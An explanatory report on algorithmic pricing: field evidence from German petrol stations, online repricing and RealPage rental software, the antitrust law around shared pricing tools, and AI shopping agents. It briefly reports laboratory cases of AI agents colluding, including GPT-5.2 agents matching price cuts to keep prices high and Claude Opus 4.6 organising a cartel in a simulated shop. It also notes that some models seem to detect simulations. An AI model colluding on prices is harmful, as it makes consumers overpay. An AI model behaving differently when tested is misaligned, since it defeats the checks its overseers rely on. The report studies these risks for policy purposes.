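Every petrol station in Germany must report each price change to a public database as it happens. The database exists to help drivers find cheap petrol, but a station's pricing software can also use it to track a nearby competitor's prices and respond immediately. This gives the software much the same opportunity that AI agents had in the simulated shops of the laboratory experiments, but with real customers.

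The evidence from real markets is mixed. Pricing software seems to have raised margins by almost 40% in small German petrol markets where every station used it, and it may have added about $25 a month to rents in the American apartments that used it. But online sellers cut their prices by 17% when they started using automatic pricing. None of this software appears to have been a language-model agent.

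Software can also raise prices without coordination, because it may detect rising demand and respond sooner than a person would. In that case, it should also cut prices sooner when demand falls. Researchers have to rule out this explanation before they can attribute higher prices to coordination.

### German petrol stations

*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) was the first field study of how pricing software affects competition. It used the prices of every petrol station in Germany from January 2016 to December 2018. Trade publications suggest that the software became widely available in 2017, but no public record shows which stations bought it.

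The researchers therefore inferred adoption from sudden changes in how a station set its prices. Clark and Ershov (2023), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, a summary by two of the study's authors, list the four habits they examined:

- how many times a day the station changed its price
- how quickly it responded to competitors' price changes
- how strongly its prices responded to the cost of crude oil
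- how strongly they responded to local weather

For each habit, the researchers found the week with the strongest evidence of a lasting change. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of its habits changed within four weeks of each other. For example, a station would count if it went from four price changes a day to nine in early June and two weeks later started responding to competitors in minutes instead of hours. More frequent price changes alone would not be enough, because a new manager could explain them. About 20% of stations qualified, and most of the changes came in the summer of 2017, when suppliers were promoting their software.

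Stations that buy pricing software may differ from other stations in ways that also affect profits, such as having better managers. To account for this, the researchers predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's stations that had adopted, because a brand's head office may subsidise new technology for all its stations regardless of local conditions. Using this method, they estimated that adoption raised a station's margin (the gap between its retail price and the wholesale price) by about 15%.

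Adopters with no competitor nearby saw no significant increase in margins. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted, and then by almost 40% compared with markets where none did. In an earlier draft, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) estimated that margins in two-station markets rose by 3.2 cents a litre and prices by 4 cents. That price increase adds €2 to the cost of filling a 50-litre tank.

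### Why every local station had to adopt

A price cut is profitable until competitors match it. If one gas station has software and the other has a manager who checks prices twice a day, the software can match the manager's cuts immediately, so the manager gains little by cutting. But the station with software can still undercut the manager and keep the extra customers for hours. Once both stations respond immediately, neither gains by cutting first.

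The stations' behaviour fits this account, in which they would be coordinating through learned responses. After every station in a market had adopted pricing algorithms, stations were more likely to match a competitor's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow a price rise. The GPT-5.2 agents in the laboratory responded to price cuts in a similar way.

Better demand forecasting doesn't explain the pattern well. Stations with no local competitor have as much use for a good forecast as any other station, but their margins didn't rise, and in the 2021 draft their highest prices fell. Stations whose only competitor hadn't adopted a pricing algorithm should also have gained from better forecasts, but margins in those markets stayed the same.

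Assad and colleagues also found that margins started to rise only about a year after all the stations in a market had adopted the software. They suggest that it needed this time to learn not to compete. Q-learning programs in laboratory experiments needed 2.5 million periods of practice, but a station that changed its price ten times a day would make fewer than 4,000 changes in a year. If the petrol software did learn to avoid price wars, it must have learned much faster. Suppliers say their programs begin by training on past data.

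The main weakness of the study is that nobody observed the software. A price war could make a station change its prices more often and respond to competitors faster, and the method would then record an adoption that never happened. The estimates also moved as the researchers revised their list of habits:

| | 2021 draft | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Pricing habits examined | 3 | 4 |
| Stations classed as adopters | about 30% | about 20% |
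| Rise in the average adopter's margin | 9% | 15% |
| Rise where all local competitors adopted | 38% (two stations) | almost 40% (two or three stations) |

The average effect depends heavily on which stations count as adopters, but the effect in markets where every station adopted barely changes with the definition. This result still comes from comparing small markets that may differ in other ways. The study also can't show whether neighbouring stations bought the same program. If they did, the supplier might have connected them, perhaps by using data from one station to set prices at another. Clark and Ershov recommend that competition authorities survey petrol stations to find out.

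### Online sellers that reset their prices

Many online sellers use repricing tools, which change a product's price automatically when a competitor's price changes. These tools usually follow fixed rules and don't learn. A common rule is to charge slightly less than the cheapest competitor.

Pricing algorithms lower prices at first. Musolff (2025), in *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion*, compared prices in an online marketplace before and after sellers started using them. Sellers that adopted one cut their prices by 16.93%, and market prices fell by 9.67%. Buyers gained because the sellers reacted to one another faster.

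Suppliers of repricing tools then developed "resetting" strategies, which regularly raise the price to try to get competitors to raise theirs. Suppose two sellers of the same kettle repeatedly undercut each other by one cent until the price falls from $30 to $22. One seller's tool then returns to $30. The other tool is still set to charge one cent less than its competitor, so it raises its price to $29.99. Both prices have risen without the sellers needing to contact each other.

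Musolff found that resetting leads competitors to raise their prices. Demand tracking probably doesn't explain the resets, because they are meant to change what competitors charge. It could explain some of the earlier price cuts, since sellers may buy a repricing tool when sales are weak or competition is getting tougher. A before-and-after comparison can't fully separate the tool's effect from the effects of those conditions.

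Coordination between sellers can even benefit shoppers by lowering prices when sellers compete in more than one way. Many online sellers also pay for advertising. If their software learns not to outbid competitors for advertising space, their costs fall and they can charge less. *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025) reports market data that fit this idea, with heavier use of algorithms going together with lower prices where comparing products takes shoppers more effort. This is a correlation based on an index of algorithm use, so it is weaker evidence than a comparison of known adopters would be.

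### How rental software recommends a rent

Large American landlords often have management companies set their rents, and those companies use pricing software. Two programs dominated the market for this software from 2005 to 2017. One was YieldStar, owned by RealPage, which settled a US government antitrust lawsuit in November 2025. The other was Lease Rent Options (LRO), which RealPage bought in December 2017.

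The exact calculations are secret, but Calder-Wang and Kim (2026), in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, use company documents to describe the main steps for YieldStar:

1. The software forecasts the supply of and demand for each type of apartment in the building.
2. It estimates how many renters a higher rent would drive away. For this, it uses anonymised rent data combined from many sources.
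3. It calculates a recommended rent for each apartment.
4. The building's manager accepts the recommendation or reviews it. Managers reportedly accept 80% to 90% of recommendations.

Competition could disappear at the second step. A building that raises its rent loses some tenants to other buildings, but fewer tenants have a reason to move when many buildings raise their rents together. Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that a typical building loses about 3% of its renters if it alone raises the rent by 1%. If all the large apartment buildings in their data did the same, they would lose only about 1.3%.

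Suppose a building has 100 apartments that rent for $1,500 a month, and each occupied apartment costs the landlord $1,000 a month. If the landlord alone raises the rent by $15, three tenants leave. The landlord gains $1,455 from the 97 who stay but loses $1,500 in profit on the three who leave, so it makes sense to keep the rent where it is. If all the other large buildings also raised their rents, only 1.3% of tenants would leave, and the landlord would gain about $1,480 and lose $650. Software would therefore recommend the increase if it used the 1.3% figure but not if it used the 3% figure. The right figure for a group of users lies between the two, because many buildings don't use the software.

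Combining landlords' data could help each landlord forecast demand while still competing, or it could help the software find the rent that is best for all its users together. The combined data alone doesn't determine which rent the software uses.

### Did rents follow demand?

Calder-Wang and Kim observed adoption more directly than the petrol researchers could. They searched archived industry surveys, press releases and social media for management companies that had announced which pricing program they used. They combined this with yearly rents and occupancy (the share of apartments with tenants) for buildings in 50 metropolitan areas from 2005 to 2019. By 2019 the data covered 37,216 buildings, a quarter of which used pricing software.

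The Great Recession of 2008–2010 provided a test of what pricing software does. Landlords using it should have cut rents faster than other landlords if it tracked demand, but kept rents up if it coordinated them.

| Comparison | Demand tracking predicts | Coordination predicts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopters and other landlords, 2009 | Lower rents, higher occupancy | Higher rents, lower occupancy | Rents 4% lower, no clear change in occupancy |
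| Adopters and other landlords, 2015–2018 | Higher rents, lower occupancy | Higher rents, lower occupancy | Rents 2–3% higher, occupancy 0.5–0.7 points lower |
| Adopters in areas with more users of the same program | Rents and occupancy move together | Higher rents, lower occupancy | Higher rents, lower occupancy |

The lower rents of 2009 are good evidence that the software tracked demand, but the size of the cut is much less certain. The estimated cut rises from 4% to about 16% when each building's adoption is predicted from the software's spread in the other cities where its management company operated.

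The higher rents after the recession fit both explanations, so they can't show coordination on their own. The comparison between neighbourhoods is more informative. During a boom, landlords without software are slow to raise rents, and their cheap apartments attract tenants. If more of these landlords install demand-tracking software, those cheap apartments become scarcer and some tenants move to buildings that already used the software. Those buildings should then have higher rents and fewer empty apartments.

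When the share of a neighbourhood's apartments using the same pricing program rose by ten percentage points, YieldStar users' rents rose by about 0.4% and their occupancy fell by 0.4 points. For LRO users, rents rose by 0.7% and occupancy fell by almost 0.6 points. Stronger demand would have filled apartments, but higher costs could also raise rents and reduce occupancy, so this comparison doesn't establish that the programs caused the rent increases.

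### A test for joint pricing

In their most direct test, Calder-Wang and Kim use data from ten cities and a model of how renters choose between buildings. They calculate the markup, or the amount above cost, that a landlord would charge if each landlord maximised its own profit, and if users of the same program instead maximised their combined profit.

Subtracting each theory's markup from the actual rent gives the cost the theory implies. This implied cost should not depend on, for example, the number of similar buildings nearby, which affects competition but not the cost of running an apartment. If a theory implies unusually high costs for buildings with few competitors, it probably understates their markup.

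In data from the years before RealPage bought LRO, a model in which users of the same program maximized their joint profit fit better than one in which they competed. There was no significant evidence of coordination between users of different programs. After the purchase, the test couldn't distinguish full coordination among all RealPage users from competition, perhaps because the company kept running the two programs separately.

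If the test is right about both LRO and YieldStar, the sharing of landlords' confidential data, which is the usual explanation for the harm, can't fully explain it. According to the government's complaint, LRO didn't need the same type and quantity of private data from competitors as YieldStar did.

The test also doesn't show how joint pricing came about. RealPage could have programmed it, or the software could have learned it. Calder-Wang and Kim point out that an error could have the same effect, since a program that ignores competitors' reactions or underestimates how many tenants will leave may also recommend rents that are too high. They use "coordination" to mean only that prices look coordinated.

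Information sharing is another possible cause. A landlord who learns from shared data that apartments are filling up across the city may raise the rent purely to increase its own profit. In the preliminary draft *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026) develop a model to separate this effect from collusion.

### What joint pricing cost renters

Calder-Wang and Kim estimate that in 2019 joint markups exceeded competitive markups by an average of $24.90 per apartment per month, or about 1.4% of the average rent in their ten cities. The median difference was about $22, and in a quarter of local markets it was at least $37. If all RealPage users had coordinated fully after the merger, the average would have been $53.

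About 4.2 million American apartments used the software, so the total would be $105 million a month, or $1.26 billion a year. The paper gives $1.5 billion, which doesn't match its monthly figure. The total assumes the ten cities are typical of the country. It leaves out any extra rent charged by landlords without the software, who could also charge more when competing buildings were expensive.

The estimate also leaves out whatever renters gained from demand tracking. The White House's *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024) likewise estimated only the cost of coordination, not the software's overall effect on rents. In Calder-Wang and Kim's model of Seattle, the software lowered rents overall in the buildings that used it in 2009, when there were few of them and demand was weak. By 2019, both coordination and demand tracking were raising rents.

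An article published by PYMNTS, based on work by Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol, offers an explanation for why joint pricing would add only 1.4% to rents. When most apartments are occupied, buildings have little room for tenants who leave a more expensive competitor, so landlords gain little by agreeing not to compete for them. Coordination would therefore be a bigger danger in a market with many empty apartments, although that is also when demand-tracking software cuts rents most.

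### Firms that hire AI pricing specialists

Research across many industries uses less direct evidence of adoption. In *The rise of AI pricing*, Adams, Fang and colleagues (2026) used online job adverts to identify American firms that were hiring people for AI pricing. They found that these firms' sales, employment and markups grew faster than those of other firms.

The effect on markups is small. According to a January 2026 bulletin from the Kansas City Fed, part of the US central bank, a firm's markups grew by an extra 0.3% in total when the AI share of its pricing jobs was one percentage point higher. A firm that charged 1.300 times its costs would instead charge about 1.304 times its costs. A markup can also grow because costs fall, so customers didn't necessarily pay more.

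The demand-tracking explanation fits this evidence well. Adams and colleagues show that their findings can be reproduced by a model of a single firm that has no competitors and uses AI to learn exactly how much customers will pay. Adopters' share prices also reacted more strongly to surprise central bank decisions, as expected if these firms adjust quickly to changing demand. Customers may still pay more under this explanation, but the cause would be firms optimising their prices separately.

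The model doesn't rule out coordination in particular industries. A comparison like the German one, between adopters whose competitors had also adopted and adopters whose competitors hadn't, could help to detect it. Job adverts also miss many adopters, such as landlords who subscribe to YieldStar and don't need to hire an AI specialist. Fast-growing firms may hire more people of every kind, including AI specialists, so the link with growth doesn't prove that AI pricing caused the growth.

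### No field evidence yet on language models

The petrol data end in 2018 and the rental data in 2019, before language models could set a shop's prices. The rental data also predate AI Revenue Management, a newer product that RealPage introduced in 2020. The repricing tools that reset prices follow simple rules, and a job advert for an AI pricing specialist doesn't show what kind of AI the firm uses.

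The UK Competition and Markets Authority's March 2026 review, *AI and collusion*, cited only the German petrol study and Musolff's work as real-world evidence supporting concern about algorithmic collusion. Its evidence on language models came from simulations. The field studies show that pricing software can raise prices for real customers, but they can't confirm that the language-model agents tested in the laboratory would do the same.

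### Losing a race to faster traders

In stock markets, by contrast, fast programs impose a measurable cost on other people without coordinating. Suppose a trader has a standing offer to sell shares at $10.00 when news raises their value to $10.01. The trader's program sends a cancellation while other firms' programs send orders to buy at $10.00. If one of those orders arrives a few millionths of a second before the cancellation, the trader loses a cent per share.

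*Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) measured these races using messages sent to the London Stock Exchange. Ordinary market data record successful trades but not failed attempts (NBER, *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*). The messages also include orders that arrived too late, which show when several firms tried to seize the same opportunity.

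The average race was worth about half a tick, the smallest amount by which a price can change. But races were so common that they acted as a tax of roughly 0.5 basis points on trading, or $5 for every $100,000 traded. Six firms accounted for more than 80% of all wins and losses. Traders who post offers cover their losses from these races by widening the gap between their buying and selling prices, so other investors pay even if they never take part in a race. Extrapolating from their London data, Aquilina and colleagues estimate the sums at stake at about $5 billion a year in stock markets worldwide.

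This cost comes from competition between firms, not from demand tracking or collusion. Each firm spends money on faster equipment to beat the others, and they could save that money if they all agreed to slow down. Banning communication between trading programs would not stop the races. The researchers estimate that changing the market's rules so that a tiny speed advantage no longer decided who got the trade would reduce the cost of trading by 17%.

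## Does competition law reach high prices that nobody agreed on?

Two shops whose AI agents match each other's price cuts can keep prices high without exchanging a message, as GPT-5.2 agents did in the laboratory. If the shops chose their agents independently, they would probably not break American competition law, and their customers could not recover what they overpaid.

Competitors that put confidential data into the same pricing software take a much bigger legal risk. In October 2026 a court approved settlements worth almost $360 million for Americans who rented from landlords using RealPage's pricing software. Several states have also passed laws against shared pricing software, but these laws do little about agents that act separately.

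### Why the law requires an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against price fixing, has prohibited contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade since 1890. The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, explained in *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc.* (2026), a case about hotel prices, that all three words require some kind of agreement, such as a "meeting of minds". European Union law similarly prohibits anti-competitive agreements and "concerted practices" between firms.

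Tacit collusion is therefore generally legal. Chen (2026), in *Reorganizing the Regulatory Toolbox*, quotes another American appeals court as saying that such collusion doesn't violate the Sherman Act "and probably shouldn't". In a 2017 submission to the OECD, which Chen also cites, the EU stated that every producer may take competitors' present and foreseeable conduct into account when changing its prices.

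Courts worry that a broader rule would discourage firms from competing. A shop that cuts its price because a rival did is usually doing what customers want. In the laboratory, sellers interested only in current profit matched part of a rival's price cut, while GPT-5.2 agents matched it in full. To punish only full matching, a judge would have to draw a line between the two responses and then tell sellers how to set their prices.

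Plaintiffs can prove an agreement without a written contract or a recorded conversation. Similar prices alone are not enough, but the Third Circuit lists further evidence that can help, such as a motive to fix prices or conduct that goes against a firm's own interest. For example, a hotel that tells its rivals how many empty rooms it has makes it easier for them to undercut it, so it has little reason to share that information unless it expects that they won't.

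### Three routes to the same high price

The easiest case for the law is software that carries out a human agreement. The CMA gives the example of two online poster sellers that agreed not to undercut each other on Amazon's marketplace and used pricing software to carry it out. The CMA found in 2016 that they had colluded, and the use of software made no difference to whether the agreement was legal.

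When competitors give data to a common supplier, lawyers compare the arrangement to a wheel. The supplier is the hub, its contracts with the competitors are the spokes, and an agreement among the competitors is the rim. The contracts are easy to prove, and most lawsuits over pricing software are about whether there is a rim.

When separate agents learn to keep prices high, there is no shared intermediary (the "hub" of a hub-and-spoke conspiracy) and no agreement among the shops (the "rim"). Each shop has told its own agent to make a profit, and the agents have learned how to price from public prices.

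Agents that can write to each other are harder to classify. The cartel that Claude Opus 4.6 organised in a simulated vending-machine business looks like an agreement, but no person made it. Chen considers it a mistake to analyse pricing systems as if they were people and would regulate their design instead, but notes that some scholars believe a language model could have the criminal intent to collude.

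### Why Las Vegas hotels won and Atlantic City hotels didn't

Two lawsuits over Cendyn's software, which recommends room prices to casino hotels, show how much depends on confidential data. In *Gibson v. Cendyn*, guests accused Las Vegas hotels of using the software to raise prices. According to Inside Class Actions' *Ninth Circuit Rejects Vegas Hotel Algorithmic Price Fixing Claims* (2025), the guests argued both that the hotels had conspired with each other and that each hotel's separate licence with Cendyn was itself an agreement that unreasonably restrained trade.

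A Nevada court rejected both arguments, and in August 2025 the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for the western United States, upheld the dismissal. The licences were agreements, but the guests also had to show that the licences restrained competition. *(Still) All About Algorithms*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that the licences did not require hotels to accept the recommended prices. The guests also did not allege that Cendyn used one hotel's confidential information to advise another. Under those conditions, a hotel could know that its competitors had bought the same software and still make an independent decision. In December 2025, the Ninth Circuit refused to rehear the case.

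In Atlantic City, guests alleged that hotels sent Cendyn their current, confidential prices and occupancy, and that its software combined this data to recommend a price to each hotel. The guests said the hotels followed the recommendations 90% of the time. They also said the hotels had abandoned a long-standing policy of keeping rooms cheap to attract gamblers, who brought in most of the profit. A hotel that abandoned this policy alone would risk losing gamblers to a competitor.

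A lower court dismissed the case because it saw no agreement among the hotels themselves. The Third Circuit reversed the dismissal in July 2026. Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026) describes it as the first federal appeals court to let such a claim proceed. The court has not decided that the hotels did anything illegal. The guests now have to prove what they alleged, including how the software worked.

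The table compares these cases with three others that Morrison Foerster and SCOCAblog's *The limits of competition regulation in an AI-driven market* describe.

| Users of the software | Did it pool competitors' confidential data? | Did it recommend prices? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Las Vegas hotels (Cendyn) | Not alleged | Yes | Dismissed |
| Atlantic City hotels (Cendyn) | Alleged | Yes | May proceed |
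| Health insurers (MultiPlan) | Alleged | Yes | May proceed |
| Mobile-home parks (Datacomp) | Alleged | No | Dismissed |
| Landlords (Yardi) | Court found no evidence | Yes | Claim failed |

The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) sees an emerging consensus that claims can survive if competitors pooled confidential data and the software used it to recommend prices. The Datacomp case fits this, since the judge thought sharing data without price recommendations was not enough. But most of these decisions are about whether a case may continue, and a court that has seen the evidence could still rule differently.

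### What RealPage agreed to change

The US Justice Department and several states sued RealPage in August 2024 and added six large landlords to the case in January 2025. The plaintiffs alleged that the landlords had agreed to share confidential data through RealPage's software and to use it in a way that aligned their rents. RealPage settled with the Department in November 2025, and a federal judge approved the settlement in May 2026. RealPage paid no fine and admitted no wrongdoing.

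The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) and the Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) set out the terms:

- **Recommending a rent.** The software may use the landlord's own data and public information, such as advertised rents, but generally not other landlords' confidential data.
- **Training the models.** RealPage may train its forecasting models on other landlords' confidential data only if it is at least 12 months old and doesn't come from a current lease. Only one model, which predicts whether tenants will renew, may learn from confidential rents.
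- **Local patterns.** The three existing models may distinguish between states but not between cities. New models trained on confidential data may not distinguish between any parts of the country.
- **Limits on price changes.** The software must let rents fall as easily as they rise.
- **Landlords' choices.** RealPage may not reward landlords for accepting its recommendations or make it harder to reject them.
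- **Meetings and surveys.** RealPage may not collect confidential data by calling landlords, or host discussions among them about pricing strategy.

The rule on price changes responds to an allegation that the software treated the bottom of its price range as a "hard floor" and the top as a "soft ceiling". Suppose it calculates that similar apartments rent for between $1,400 and $1,800. According to the complaint, it would sometimes recommend more than $1,800 but never less than $1,400. Under the rule, if a landlord lets it go 5% above the ceiling, to $1,890, it must also be able to go 5% below the floor, to $1,330.

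The settlement allows a few exceptions. For example, if a building has less than two years of its own records and its owner has no comparable building, data may come from another owner's building in a different metropolitan area. A monitor will check compliance for three years, which may be extended by 18 months, and the Department may inspect the software's code. The settlement lasts seven years, although the Department can end it after four.

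Year-old data is little help in spotting a competitor's price cut, so the settlement should make it harder to respond to cuts that landlords keep confidential. But the software can still react immediately to advertised rents. The limits on data may also leave part of the problem unaddressed, since Calder-Wang and Kim found signs of joint pricing even among users of LRO, which relied less on competitors' confidential data.

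The Justice Department's case continues against other defendants. Landlords Cortland, Greystar and LivCor settled in 2025, and the Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2026) describes a proposed September 2026 settlement with Pinnacle, another landlord. Pinnacle would generally have to avoid outside software that uses other landlords' confidential data or was trained on it. The software's supplier would have to certify that its product complies, or Pinnacle would get a monitor.

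### What renters got back

The federal settlement with RealPage does not compensate renters for any past losses. Anyone injured by an antitrust violation may sue for three times their loss plus legal costs, but the settlement neither helps nor hinders such lawsuits. It contains no finding that RealPage broke the law, so renters who sue have to prove that themselves.

Renters sued RealPage and about 50 landlords. On 15 October 2026 the court approved 37 settlements with 41 defendants, worth $359,925,000 in total, according to *RealPage Federal Antitrust Class Action*, a page by Robins Kaplan, one of the renters' law firms. Strupp (2026), in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*, reported the case as settled, but Robins Kaplan says it continues against other defendants. RealPage is not on the list of settling defendants on the official settlement website, Angeion Group's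 *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*.

People who rented an apartment in a building licensed for the software between October 2018 and November 2025 can claim until 29 January 2027. The money comes to about $86 for each of the 4.2 million apartments that used the software, before legal fees. That would cover about three and a half months of the estimated $25 monthly overcharge, out of a period of seven years. The comparison is rough, because many renters won't claim, the overcharge is disputed and the remaining defendants may still pay.

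Tenants in other buildings get nothing from these settlements, although some of them may also have paid more. They would have to prove that other landlords' conduct raised their rent, which is harder.

States have also recovered money. Greystar agreed to pay $7 million to nine states, and the District of Columbia settled with two more landlords for $9.3 million. North Carolina's own case against RealPage was still active in May 2026.

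### State laws on shared algorithms

California's AB 325, which took effect on 1 January 2026, prohibits firms from using or distributing a "common pricing algorithm" as part of an agreement to restrain trade. The definition covers any method that two or more people use and that relies on competitors' data, public or confidential, to recommend or influence a price. The law also prohibits firms from coercing others to adopt an algorithm's recommendations.

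Two shops that each used GPT-5.2 to set prices in response to competitors' public prices would arguably be using a common pricing algorithm. But they would break the law only if they had agreed to restrain trade or one had coerced the other. An algorithm that uses only a firm's own data does not meet the definition of a common pricing algorithm.

The original bill went much further and, according to SCOCAblog, would have prohibited firms in the same market from using the same pricing algorithm, whatever data it used. Legislators removed that ban because it might have deterred useful software. The ban still would not have covered shops whose agents ran on different models, although such agents can also keep prices high.

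The biggest practical effect of California's AB 325 may be on procedure. Plaintiffs need only a plausible claim that a conspiracy existed, and no longer have to allege facts that rule out independent conduct. This makes it easier to reach the stage where they can demand a company's internal documents, which matters when they can't see how its software works.

New York's law applies only to rental housing. Since 15 December 2025 it has prohibited landlords from setting rents with algorithms that analyse information from several landlords, even if the information is public or old, according to Morrison Foerster. RealPage challenged the law in November 2025, arguing that it violated the constitutional rights to free speech and due process. Connecticut also restricts rental pricing software but allows it to use competitors' public data.

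### The British alternative

In March 2026, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) said that it may be able to deal with coordination through a market investigation, without having to establish whether the firms had a common understanding or whether that understanding was tacit or explicit. The UK's ordinary ban on collusion does require an agreement or concerted practice, and firms that break it face fines of up to 10% of their annual turnover.

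A market investigation is the existing power best suited to agents that separately learn to keep prices high. It is less useful to people who have already overpaid, because it aims to fix the market and doesn't establish that anyone broke the law. The CMA's other tools mostly depend on somebody knowing about a cartel. The CMA offers informants up to £250,000 and gives leniency to firms that confess, but if two agents have learned to match price cuts, there may be no one to inform on them.

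### Should firms be liable for what their agents learn?

Some scholars and officials want to widen the legal definition of "agreement" to cover algorithms that have the same effect as one. Others would make the designers of such algorithms liable. SCOCAblog discusses a more limited version that would make a firm liable if it knew or should have known that its algorithm facilitated collusion. If these laws let injured buyers sue, as the Sherman Act does, they could recover an overcharge that nobody had agreed on.

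A rule that depends on what a firm should have known would be hard to apply. A shopkeeper could, in good faith, write the same prompt that led GPT-4 agents to near-monopoly profits. The rule could also give firms a reason not to check how their agents behave.

Requiring tests before use would remove that incentive. A firm could run its agent in a simulated market, force a competitor to cut its price and see whether the agent matches the cut in full. The CMA already advises firms to stress-test the wording of prompts and explicitly instruct agents not to collude. In Garra's experiment, however, a written warning was not enough to restore competitive prices. A single test could also miss the problem, because GPT-5.2's prices varied widely between sessions and some models show signs of detecting simulations.

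Chen would regulate the structure of pricing systems instead of looking for collusion, focusing on whether a system commits a firm to a fixed way of responding, what data it uses and whether several firms get it from the same supplier. A regulator could, for example, limit how quickly petrol stations' software may respond to a price cut, so that the first station to cut its price has time to win customers. The same limit might hurt people who shop online, where automatic pricing at first made products cheaper. Such rules would also protect only future buyers unless a legislature gave past buyers a right to sue.

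Limits on shared data are the most developed reform, since the RealPage settlement and several state laws already contain them. They are relatively easy to check because an inspector can see which data went into a program. But agents that learn from public prices don't need confidential data. California's Law Revision Commission has proposed a specialist regulator for digital markets, modelled on the British system. This regulator could choose different rules for different industries.

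### The case against new rules

In *Are Algorithms Enabling Automated Collusion?*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Gardner and Londoño (2026) argue that new laws would punish ordinary competition. Firms have to track competitors' prices to compete, and software makes this affordable for small firms that can't hire analysts. Gardner and Londoño think existing law already distinguishes well between harmless and harmful software. It cleared the Las Vegas hotels, which were not accused of pooling confidential data, and led RealPage to change its products.

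That argument is persuasive for shared software, although settlements bind only the parties that sign them. It is weaker for separate agents, which neither case involved and which existing law has no clear way to deal with. Gardner and Londoño reply that high prices appear in experiments only under special conditions, such as few sellers and no new competitors, and that governments should make markets easier to enter. The experiments partly support them, since a market with five sellers was almost competitive. But many towns have only two or three petrol stations, and opening another takes far longer than installing pricing software.

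## What happens to people who shop or bargain without an agent?

Someone who needs a kettle can compare prices on a few shops' websites and buy one. Other customers may send an AI agent to do this, and a shop may use its own agent to respond. Someone who shops without an agent takes no part in those exchanges but buys from the same shops, so the agents can affect what that person pays and what is left in stock.

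Shopping agents could help or hurt people who don't have one. Agents that compare prices give shops a reason to charge everybody less, unless the shops can reserve their best offers for agents. The main marketplace experiments gave every buyer an agent, so they compare people with weak and strong agents and don't measure what happens to people without one. In one market for real goods, having a weaker agent cost people about $2.50 per deal when the median price was $12.

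### How two agents complete a purchase

Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, describe a simulated market built mainly at Microsoft, with a protocol that covers a whole purchase. Suppose a customer wants empanadas from a restaurant with free parking:

1. **Registration.** The customer's agent and the restaurants' agents sign up with the market. Each restaurant's agent supplies a short description.
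2. **Discovery.** The customer's agent searches and gets a list of restaurants.
3. **Negotiation.** It messages some of them to ask about the menu and the parking, and their agents reply.
4. **Offer.** A restaurant's agent sends a proposal that lists items, quantities and prices.
5. **Payment.** The customer's agent accepts by sending a payment that names the proposal.

An agent can ask fifty restaurants about parking with almost no effort, while a person without one has to phone each restaurant that doesn't post the answer on its website.

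A real purchase can combine several public protocols, each handling part of the job. Bansal and colleagues describe the first four in the table, and *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (Guo, Xu and Zhang, 2026) describes the last.

| Protocol | Developer | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Model Context Protocol (MCP) | Anthropic | Connects an agent to tools and data |
| Agent2Agent (A2A) | Google | Carries messages between agents |
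| Agent Communication Protocol (ACP) | IBM | Carries messages between agents |
| Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) | Google, with over 60 organisations including Mastercard and PayPal | Handles payments by agents, using digitally signed "mandates" |
| Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) | Google | Standardises dealings between AI services, merchants and payment providers |

Amazon's Buy for Me feature buys products from outside merchants at a customer's request. According to Guo and colleagues, Amazon's wider programme for showing these merchants' goods includes more than 100 million products, tens of millions of which are eligible for Buy for Me.

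### Who shops with an agent?

Shopping with AI is growing fast. Guo and colleagues cite Adobe's estimate that generative AI tools sent about eight times as many visits to American retail websites in the 2025 holiday season as a year earlier, though from a low base. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (Affonso, 2026) reports that ChatGPT's shopping features are available to over 700 million weekly users and that 250 million customers have used Rufus, Amazon's shopping assistant.

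It is hard to tell from these figures who shops without an agent, because many people who ask Rufus about kettles still choose and pay for one themselves. The figures also don't show whether people without an agent are older, poorer or just uninterested, which matters for judging how much a higher price would harm them.

### When agents lower the price for everyone

In an invented example, a shop buys kettles for $20 each and has 100 potential customers. A rival charges $30. Twenty customers compare prices and will buy from the shop only if it matches the rival. The other 80 don't compare and will pay up to $40. The shop charges $40 because that earns it more. It loses the 20 who compare but makes 80 × $20 = $1,600. At $30, it would sell to everyone but make only 100 × $10 = $1,000.

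Then 40 of the 80 customers get agents that compare prices for them. At $40 the shop would now make only 40 × $20 = $800, so it cuts the price to $30. The 40 customers who still shop without agents save $10 each. The agents haven't coordinated, since each compared prices only for its own user.

Hadfield and Koh expect that agents' lower search costs can intensify competition in this way. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues add in *The Coasean Singularity?* that agents should make it harder for firms to profit from customers' mistakes, such as choosing a phone contract that doesn't suit how much they call. Unaided buyers could also learn from other people's agents. In the model of *Consumer Search and Social Learning in Agentic Markets* (2026), feedback from early buyers guides later buyers. If that feedback were public, it would also help people without agents.

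But easier searching doesn't always lower prices. Shahidi and colleagues point out that price differences between sellers persisted online, though many economists had expected the internet to eliminate them. When products differ, a buyer who has found exactly the right one is less willing to switch to save money, so its seller can charge more. Agents may strengthen this effect by finding better matches. Sellers' agents could also keep prices high by matching each other's cuts, as some did in the laboratory.

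Guo and colleagues show mathematically how AI shopping could raise or lower prices. Their model has three products of high, middle and low quality, and a shopping platform that hosts two of them. Without AI, customers compare only those two. An AI assistant considers all three and recommends the best two for each customer. If the platform hosts the high- and low-quality products, the assistant causes both their prices to fall by introducing the middle product as a competitor.

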